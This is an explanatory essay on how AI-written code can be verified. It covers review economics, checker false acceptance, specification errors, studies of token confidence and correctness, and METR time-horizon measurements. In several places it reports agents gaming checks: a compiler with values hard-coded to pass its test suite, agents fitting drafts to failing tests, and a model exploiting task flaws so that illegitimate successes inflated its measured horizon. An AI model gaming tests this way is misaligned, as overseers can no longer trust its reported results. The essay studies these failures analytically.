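Factories face the same choice about whether to inspect parts from suppliers. In 1986, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above a tipping point, and none if it is below. Baudin (2017) describes this tipping point as a ratio of costs. The condition for code reduces to a similar rule, r < R/L, when reviewers catch everything. If all items carry the same risk, spot checks don't minimise the cost in either setting, because any reason to check one item applies to all of them. But errors cost more in some functions than in others.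 At r = 0.56%, a $20 review pays off only where an error would cost more than about $5,900, so a company might review its payment code but not the code for its internal charts.

Software also departs from two of the assumptions that SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists for Deming's rule: the factory tests every final product before it leaves, and a product with a defective part always fails that test. A wrong function, however, can pass every test and reach users. According to Boehm and Basili, fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during design, or about five times as much for small, non-critical systems.

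Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs. If the company in the example pays only a tenth of the $10,000, a review is worth $3.40 to it instead of $34. The company will drop the review, even though the review is worth more than it costs when users' losses are included.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict something similar for the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theoretical model, people can safely hand a task to AI agents when the agents cost less than human workers and people can also afford to verify the results. The cost of automation falls as computing power grows. The cost of verification depends on scarce expert time and on how long an error takes to appear, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. Where agents are cheap and verification is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy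 agents without verifying their work, because each company gains from doing so while others share the risk.

Using another model as the reviewer would make R very small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two AI reviewers together found 56.7% of planted errors, close to the human median. Treated as a second checker, an automatic reviewer like this has a false acceptance rate of about 43% if each incorrect program contains one error. If it misses errors independently of the first checker and rejects no correct code, a falls from 0.05 to 0.022, r falls to 0.24%, and the $20 human review is no longer worth its cost. But r stays at 0.56% if both checkers miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two can share blind spots.

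### Repeated attempts at a task the model cannot solve

Retrying leaves the residual error rate unchanged only if every task gives the model the same chance of success. Real tasks vary, and some are beyond the model altogether. On those, q is zero and every draft is wrong, but the checker may eventually accept one. Over k tries, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

A checker that catches 19 out of 20 wrong programs (a = 0.05) has a 92% chance of accepting at least one in 50 wrong tries. With a = 0.001, the chance is 4.9%.

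Now suppose that a model always solves 90% of its tasks and never solves the other 10%. The residual error rate is 0.56% with one try per task, as before, but it rises to 1.6% with up to three tries and 9.3% with up to 50, which is almost the same as the 10% rate without any check. Limiting the number of tries therefore reduces errors, and an answer that passes after several failures is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first try.

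The 92% figure holds only if each wrong draft has an independent 5% chance of passing. If instead one test suite in 20 accepts anything and the other 19 never accept a wrong draft, 50 tries lead to a false acceptance on only 5% of the impossible tasks. False acceptances can also be more common than the formula predicts, because an agent sees which tests failed and can fit its next draft to them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, and reports that it contains values hard-coded only to pass the test suite. Training against a checker can have a similar effect. *The Verification Horizon* argues that optimisation widens the gap between what a checker measures and what people want.

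Many retries therefore require a checker with a very low a. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean, recommends a small trusted core of a few thousand lines that checks every step of a proof. Nobody then has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Even so, a isn't exactly zero. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear valid. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. De Moura also recommends comparing the results of independent versions of the core, written in different languages, which helps as long as they don't share a bug.

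### Errors in the specification

Every checker compares code with some version of the specification. For a test suite, that version is a list of inputs and expected outputs, and for a proof checker it is a set of formal statements. If the specification is wrong, code that follows it will still pass.

Let u be the share of specifications that don't match what the user wants, and suppose that a program written to a wrong specification is useless. The share of accepted programs that fail the user is then

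1 − (1 − u)(1 − r)

or roughly u + r. If u is 1%, the total is 1.6% with the a = 0.05 checker and still 1% with a perfect one. A program of 50 functions would do what the user wants at most 61% of the time. A reviewer who knew what the user wanted and caught 60% of these errors would save $60 per function at the earlier prices, so some human review would remain worthwhile even at r = 0. It might be a review of the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code.

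The danger is greatest when the same model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose a model misinterprets the instruction for `running_totals` to mean that the last total should be left out. It writes `<` in the loop and a test that expects `[3, 8]` for `[3, 5, 2]`, so the incorrect function passes. De Moura writes that testing "finds nothing" when tests and code share the same wrong assumptions. In *Verifiability is the Limit*, the programmer Alperen Keles concludes that people can hand over the writing of code but can only push verification "up to a different layer", because someone still has to confirm that the tests match the intent.

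Even an instruction that looks exact can leave the intent unclear. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three returned the obvious one-line translation. But C leaves the result undefined when the number is already the largest that fits, while Python produces a larger number. Whether the translation is right depends on what the C programmer expected to happen in that case. Neither the code nor the request contains that information, so a checker built from the same request couldn't determine whether the translation is right.

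Formal proofs remove many other errors, but not errors in the specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reports three bugs in Cryspen's formally verified code, two of them in the mathematical specification.

A proof also covers only what someone chose to prove. De Moura describes how Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for data under one gigabyte. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy this guarantee, so other checks have to establish that the files get smaller. The blogger kirancodes then had an AI agent run the new library 105 million times on altered inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archives, and a memory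 error in the underlying Lean software, which the proofs assume to be correct.

Attempting a proof exposes some errors in a specification. If two requirements contradict each other, or the code relies on an unstated assumption, the proof fails and someone has to find out why. But if the specification is consistent and describes the wrong behavior, the proof can succeed without revealing the mistake.

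Writing down the intent can be easier than writing the program, though. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that a faster version does the same thing. For running totals, the slow version could add up the list from the beginning for every element, with no loop condition to get wrong. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, which he considers progress because a specification takes far less work than a proof.

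Full automation here means using code that no person has reviewed, but a person can still write or approve the specification. Someone has to decide what the program is for, and two people may decide differently. De Moura mentions medical devices and voting systems as cases where defining "correct" involves values as well as logic.

### Verifiability and the order of automation

If a check matters this much, tasks with good checks should be the first that AI takes over. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls "verifier's law". He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and people can use the result to tell which of two solutions is better. People can also prepare a task so that it is easier to verify. Reading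 code to check it is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking any new solution is quick.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* makes the same prediction by considering how models practise. A model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy writes that ordinary software automates what people can specify, whereas AI "easily automates what you can verify". His argument concerns training, where rewards for working code raise q. The checker also rejects wrong drafts during use, which is the effect the residual error formula describes. A task with a good checker benefits from both effects, so together they support this order more strongly than either would alone.

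The argument also applies within software. In *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, Beckett (2026) says that models write code well but still struggle to change the structure of a large database while customers are using it. He attributes the difference mainly to the lack of a comparable feedback loop for database changes, and less to a shortage of training data.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. Researchers build benchmarks out of tasks they can verify, which weakens this evidence, because progress on other tasks could be just as fast and much harder to see. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) tested this on a small scale. It gave 12 models from a three-year period the same hard-to-verify task, reproducing a piece of research, and found steady improvement from early on. The earliest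 models got so little right that an automatic check could hardly have scored their work. How verifiable a task appears may therefore depend partly on how good the models already are.

Verifiability isn't sufficient either. In a later post, Keles gives the example of factoring a large number into primes. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but a wrong answer doesn't show how to improve it, so a model has nothing to learn from its failures. He proposes "verifiable progress" as the better criterion. Wei's law partly allows for this, since it covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and his fifth property is a measure of progress. Most code provides this information, because a program that passes seven tests out of ten is usually closer to working than one that passes none.

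Another objection is that "hard to verify" isn't a single category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the essay expects AI to take over tasks that are only expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. This fits the cost condition. An expensive check only raises the cost, but if people disagree about what counts as correct, q and r have no clear meaning.

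Whether people can be left out also depends on the stakes. If 10% of functions are wrong and there is no automatic checker, a $20 review isn't worth its price when an error costs less than about $330. A throwaway script or a web page for a party among friends therefore needs neither a checker nor a reviewer. Even when errors are expensive, companies may automate tasks that nobody can afford to verify, as Catalini and colleagues fear, if others bear most of the losses.

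## Measurements of token probability: does confidence predict working code?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so these probabilities are available even for programs without tests. If high probabilities usually meant working code, software could use them, with almost no extra computation, to decide which programs to accept and which to send to a reviewer. Experiments have found that confidence, as measured by these probabilities, carries some information about correctness. How much depends on the model, the tasks and how researchers combine the token probabilities, and in some experiments the programs with the highest confidence failed most often.

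### How to score a confidence measure

Token probability covers only the token that the model wrote. Entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have written instead. At each position it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. If `<=` has 0.9 and `<` has 0.1, it is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and an even split between the two gives 0.69.

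A study then has to combine the token probabilities into one score per program. Averaging, the obvious method, can hide a low probability at the token that matters. Suppose every token in a 50-token function has a probability of 0.99, and a second function differs only in one comparison operator, which has a probability of 0.5. The average falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the minimum falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

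A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 90% of the programs with a score of 0.9 pass their tests. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. If 72% of programs pass, giving every program a confidence score of 0.72 results in a Brier score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The skill score is the fraction by which a method reduces this baseline error, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

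AUROC ignores the scale of the score and looks only at the order. It is the chance that a random correct program gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The following table shows what different values would mean for a checker. It assumes that 90% of programs are correct, that the cut-off lets through 5% of the wrong ones, and that the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width:

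| AUROC | Correct programs accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 1.0% |

The example checker in the previous section had the same false acceptance rate, but it accepted 98% of correct programs and left a residual error rate of 0.56%, so even a score with an AUROC of 0.9 is a poor substitute for it.

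### Calibration of early code models

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now long out of date, in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to complete a method for clearing jobs from a list. It wrote a plausible but wrong line with an average token confidence of 91%. Across thousands of line completions, only 52% of those with average confidence above 90% passed their tests. High confidence did improve the odds, because only 29% to 33% of each model's line completions passed overall.

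Codex was well calibrated on whether its next token matched the original code. Training on next-token prediction rewards this kind of calibration, but it doesn't reward a model for accurately predicting whether the finished line will pass a test.

Spiess and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which uses known test results to fit a curve from raw confidence to the chance of passing. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, rescaling the product of all token probabilities gave a skill score of 0.15. The best score for line completion was 0.09, and no score for program repair exceeded 0.05. These scores are low, but the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The fitted curve didn't work well on other tasks. When they fitted it on line completion and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, much worse than giving every program the same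 confidence.

Rescaling can also make an uninformative score look well calibrated. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the fitted curve gives every program roughly the overall pass rate. These values are calibrated on average but useless for choosing between programs, a problem Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse".

### Overconfident failure

Rathnasuriya and Yang ran the broadest test of such signals on small open models. They call a program an overconfident failure if it fails its tests but has confidence as high as that of programs that pass. They tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP (a set of introductory Python problems), both with stricter tests than the originals. For each program, they calculated 17 signals from the generation stage, based on token probabilities, differences between repeated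 samples, or another model's judgment of the code. They calculated six more from the model's state after it had read the prompt but before it wrote any code.

None of the 17 signals reached an AUROC of 0.70 for any combination of model and benchmark. The best signal for each combination scored between 0.598 and 0.696, and it was rarely the same one. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because picking the best of 17 signals on the same data favors those that scored well by chance. The samples are also small. OpenCoder failed only 36 HumanEval tasks, so an AUROC of 0.64 there has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1.

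On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks that call functions from 139 libraries, average confidence for two of the models was higher in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's average was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder's was 0.920 and 0.897. Confidence in the least confident tenth of the tokens was also higher in failing programs. Accepting only the most confident quarter of CodeLlama's programs would have yielded 285 programs, none of which passed, while a random quarter would have contained about 19 that passed.

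This reversal should be interpreted with caution. Qwen2.5-Coder passed only 8.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, against 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, even though the two models scored almost the same on the other benchmarks. Its confidence also varied far more across failed programs than across successful ones. One possible explanation is that some of its outputs were broken or repetitive, with every token easy to predict. A simple filter might catch those outputs, but it couldn't catch a well-formed program with a wrong idea in it.

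Selection worked better on the stricter MBPP. Accepting the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's programs raised the pass rate from 46% to 66%, and accepting the most confident quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's raised it from 66% to 80%. The same filter had no effect on the pass rate of OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models, so a team could not have tuned a confidence threshold on one model and reused it on another.

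Rathnasuriya and Yang then looked at three things that might be expected to help:

- **Instruction tuning**, which trains a model on example requests and good answers, raised confidence in wrong programs. In OpenCoder's failed MBPP programs, the average rose from 0.869 to 0.922. Confidence in correct programs rose by a similar amount, so AUROC stayed near 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.
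- **Recalibration** fixed the scale and little else. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, which looks dramatic. A forecaster who gave every program the 6.5% pass rate would also have scored 0.061. The highest skill score for any model, signal and method was 0.041.
- **Abstention prompts** told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". OpenCoder, asked to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, wrote code that checked for a sum of two squares. The other models also tended to write code instead of declining, but the evidence here consists of examples and a general description, without a rate of refusals.

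### Looking at the most uncertain tokens

Most of these signals are computed over the whole program. *Code Is More Than Text* argues that this is a mistake for code because of token fragility. If one wrong operator can break a program, the paper reasons, the useful uncertainty should be concentrated in a few places. Its alternative, top-K entropy, averages the entropy of only the K most uncertain tokens. Performance improved as K rose from one to five and then levelled off, so the paper uses five.

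The experiment covered five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of Python tasks. Two sets came from APPS, a collection of competition problems, and the others were HumanEval and MBPP. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets. It also includes the share of self-written tests that each program passed, and a combined score that mixes this share with top-5 entropy and the agreement between ten plain-language plans for the same task:

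| Model | Entropy of all tokens | Top-5 entropy | Self-written tests | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.728 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.599 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.588 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.673 | 0.764 | 0.791 |

Top-5 entropy beat the ordinary average for every model, by 0.065 to 0.126, which is good evidence for the idea behind it. But its score varied a lot between models, and the paper's headline result, for Qwen3-14B, is the best of them.

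The combined score averages 0.776 across the five models, and self-written tests alone reach 0.752. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing entropy lowered it only to 0.746. Entropy mattered more on other tasks. For Qwen3-14B on the introductory APPS problems, top-5 entropy alone scored 0.813, higher than the combination's 0.792. Still, the 0.776 average comes mainly from running the code, which is a weak automatic check, so it should not be cited as evidence that a model's confidence predicts whether its code works.

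The paper also separated code from comments, for Qwen3-14B only. Top-5 entropy scored 0.716 on code tokens and 0.375 on comment tokens, so programs whose comments had higher entropy were correct more often. A score near 0.5 would be unsurprising, since people can word a comment in many ways without affecting the program, but a score this far below it is harder to explain. Leaving out the comments slightly lowered the score, from 0.728 on all tokens to 0.716 on code alone.

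*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest comparison for closed models, with tests of two versions of GPT-4o and three of Gemini 2.5. On Python problems from programming contests, the average token probability (a geometric mean) scored 0.580 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the entropy of the least certain token scored 0.770. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 0.729 for the average and 0.768 for the least certain token. In SQL, the language of database queries, the least certain token scored 0.623 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the average was close to guessing.

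The same study asked each model whether its finished code was correct and recorded the probability of the answer "True". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this probability scored 0.815 in Python, better than any measure based on the code's tokens, but 0.616 in Java. Agreement between sampled programs usually scored higher, but measuring it requires generating several extra drafts.

### Uncertainty where the code goes wrong

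All these scores apply to whole programs. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for where a program first goes wrong. They took the HumanEval functions that a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model had got wrong, compared their structure with that of the reference solutions, and had people confirm the first difference that changed the meaning. They found 46 such differences, for example a `return` where the function needed a `for` loop. The median entropy was 1.26 at these positions and 0.03 at the other 2,889. Of the 46 differences, 87% were at the start of a line.

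This can be consistent with the weak results for whole programs because wrong turns are so rare. Half of the wrong turns (23) had an entropy above 1.26. If only one in twenty ordinary positions was also above that level, there would be 144 of those, six times as many. Correct programs also contain uncertain positions, wherever the model could have continued in several good ways, so high entropy is not good evidence of an error even though it is common among errors.

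Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, found a similar pattern in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. Of more than 210,000 tokens from a fine-tuned model, over 80% had an entropy below 0.15. The uncertain tokens were mostly at decisions about control and timing, which fits the idea that only a few tokens are key. Their data don't show how many of these were wrong.

AdaDec puts the signal to use during writing, where a false alarm costs only some computing time. It works as follows:

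1. At each step, software calculates the entropy and compares it with a threshold learned for that model.
2. Below the threshold, the model writes its most probable token as usual.
3. Above it, the software takes the three most probable tokens and lets the model continue each one for up to five more tokens.
4. It keeps the candidate whose continuation has the highest average log-probability.

The software paused at about 6.75% of steps. Across nine open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, pass@1 rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points on the stricter HumanEval, 7.6 on the stricter MBPP and 4.5 on DevEval, whose tasks come from real code repositories. Beam search, which follows three candidates to the end, gained 3.1, 4.0 and 1.5 points. The software's largest gain, from 9.5% to 30.4%, was with the smallest model, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder gained only one point on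 the same tasks. Local uncertainty can therefore help a weak model choose a better token. The method does not check whether the finished program works, so the programs it improves still need testing.

### Correctness signals inside the network

Before a model calculates token probabilities in its last step, it represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Hidden states may contain information that the probabilities lose. Rathnasuriya and Yang found a hint of this in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. In many middle and later layers, the hidden states of failing programs spread over more directions than those of passing programs, even when confidence was similar.

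*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, tested the idea directly on four newer open models by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from one hidden state whether a program would pass its tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, the probe for Qwen3-Coder reached an AUROC of 0.90 using the hidden state at the last token of the code. The best probes for the other three models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. These are by far the highest scores for any method here that doesn't run the code or generate more of it.

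Probes were less successful on library-heavy code. On BigCodeBench with short instructions, the best probes scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored lower there, at 0.58 to 0.65, while probes trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench. Training a probe also requires thousands of programs with known test results, so somebody has to build a checker first.

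A more elaborate probe in the thesis scored 0.877 when given only the high-entropy tokens of Qwen3-Coder's programs and 0.896 when given only the low-entropy tokens. The gap is small and comes from one model, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the uncertain tokens held most of the information.

A probe can also point to suspicious lines in a program already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three lines it ranked most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time. This may be less useful than it sounds, because 17% or 42% of all lines in these programs counted as faulty, depending on the model, so three lines chosen at random would often have included one too.

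### Why the studies disagree

Averaging explains part of the disagreement, since focusing on a few uncertain tokens helped in most settings. It can't explain why the same score does well on one benchmark and badly on another. MBPP is the clearest case. Top-5 entropy scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on it for the five models in *Code Is More Than Text*, but up to 0.81 on introductory APPS problems. Bouchard and colleagues got lower scores in Java than in Python and suspect Java's repetitive boilerplate. But their Java tasks are a translation of MBPP, while their Python tasks are contest problems, so they may have measured a difference between benchmarks. When *Code Is More Than Text* gave Qwen3-Coder-30B versions of the HumanEval tasks in both languages, Java scored higher, at 0.690 against 0.591. (This is only a rough comparison, because the model failed just nine of the Python tasks.)

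MBPP may be hard to predict because its descriptions leave things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 91% of the contest problems but only 53% of the much simpler Java tasks. Qwen3-14B passed 54% of MBPP, but 98% of a sample of 100 tasks when it also received an outline of the reference solution. The outline also revealed the method, but the method is rarely the obstacle in introductory problems. If a model misinterprets a vague request, it can assign high probability to every token of the wrong program, and then no way of combining those probabilities will reveal the error.

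Task difficulty, by contrast, can make a score look better than it is. AUROC compares programs for different tasks, so a score that only tracks task difficulty will do well. Two results suggest this happens. For CodeLlama on HumanEval, the best signal from before the model wrote any code reached 0.70, slightly more than the best signal from the code itself. The probe for Qwen3-Coder already scored 0.86 at the first token of the response, compared with 0.90 at the end of the code. A score that tracks difficulty is useful for deciding what a person should review, but not for choosing between two drafts of the same function.

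A wide range of difficulty could also explain why recalibration failed badly for Rathnasuriya and Yang but did well elsewhere. On another set of Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench, which the thesis used for a comparison, Platt scaling had a skill score of 0.38 and the probe had 0.59. But that set included answers with no code, which are easy to mark as failures.

Model size has no consistent effect on how well token probability predicts working code. Qwen3-32B scored much lower than Qwen3-14B on the same tasks, 0.599 against 0.728. Within the Gemini 2.5 family, average token probability became less informative as the models improved. In Python, its AUROC fell from 0.761 for Flash-Lite to 0.691 for Flash and 0.580 for Pro, while pass@1 rose from 67% to 91%. The AUROC for the least certain token's probability stayed between 0.77 and 0.80.

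### From open models to closed frontier models

Researchers work with open models because they can read every probability and hidden state. None of the models tested is close to today's frontier, and even the newest closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, date from 2024 and 2025. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether their results extend to larger proprietary models, and Bouchard and colleagues warn against assuming that theirs apply to open models. Results also differ between models of similar size, so nobody can infer a current frontier model's AUROC from these numbers.

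The cause of overconfident failure is more likely to carry over to frontier models than the degree of overconfidence, because these models also assign probabilities to tokens, and a fluent program can still do the wrong thing. As models improve, their confidence may become less useful for catching the failures that remain. They should make fewer mistakes on difficult steps, where they tend to be uncertain, so a larger share of their failures should come from misread or incomplete requests, where they may be confident. The Gemini figures fit this prediction for average confidence, but they come from one family of models. Developers could also counteract this effect by training models to recognise their own failures.

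A company that wants to use a closed model's confidence would have to compare it with test results on the company's own tasks, and repeat this after each model update. It would also need access to the token probabilities, and normally only the developer can train a probe on the hidden states. Present evidence best supports using confidence to decide which programs to test or review first. Accepting code without testing or review would require a much lower false acceptance rate than any of these experiments found at a practical rejection rate.

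## Experiments on length: does the error rate stay constant?

The compounding formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, assumes that a model is as likely to make an error on the hundredth step as on the first. Testing this assumption requires a task that gets longer without getting harder, which is difficult to arrange with real programs.

### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word had the value −64, the right answer was −7. The model was given the knowledge and the plan it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps.

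The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. An accuracy of 95.5% on every step would make that chance 50%, so accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

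When the models only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, with no total to remember, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they had to look up the numbers, add them and keep the total.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. By this measure, the error rate rose over the turns even though every step was equally hard.

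### Errors planted in the history

Later turns might go worse because the model has more text to read and because that text contains more of its own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But accuracy dropped as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. This is exposure bias on the scale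 of whole steps. Because the researchers controlled the errors, the experiment is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. One possible cause is their training, which rewards correct answers and not just likely text. Another is that the software deleted old reasoning from the history, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

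Some simpler remedies failed. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when the history contained worked reasoning for every turn. Asking models to recheck the old total before each new turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the process. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but a running sum requires nothing older than the last total, while programming often requires information from much earlier.

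It is less clear how much self-conditioning affects agents on realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, none of which tested coding, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

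Solved for length, the compounding formula gives the number of steps H that a model with step accuracy p can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate and a step accuracy of 99%, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. On a benchmark of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny, but it allows tasks ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the possible length at both accuracies:

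| Success rate required | Steps at 99% accuracy | Steps at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can give an illusion of slowing progress. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because their experiment contradicts its assumption of constant accuracy. If the error rate rises during a task, a model will complete fewer steps than its first-step accuracy predicts.

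They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tested could add up no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. These counts are dated, since all three models are from 2025. In a later experiment, language models completed a task of more than a million steps with the help of voting at each step.

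Models have also got better at answering without reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a mixed set of tasks, graded by how long they take people. Without reasoning, the model probably had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same evaluators had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour. The test also doesn't show whether Astra still self-conditions, because that would require planting errors.

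### Time horizons for software

The best-known measurements of task length in software also use human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

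The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

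*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend applies to work whose results can be clearly checked. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

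Full automation would usually need a much higher success rate than either horizon uses, since even at the 80% horizon one task in five fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Cheating is one of two reasons why individual horizons are also uncertain. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its tasks, METR (2026) got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours by counting those runs as failures, 71 hours by discarding them and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. According to Metavert, an earlier METR review found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. These false acceptances make an agent look more reliable on long tasks than it is.

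The other reason is that the human times are uncertain. METR employee Ajeya Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

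### A half-life for agents

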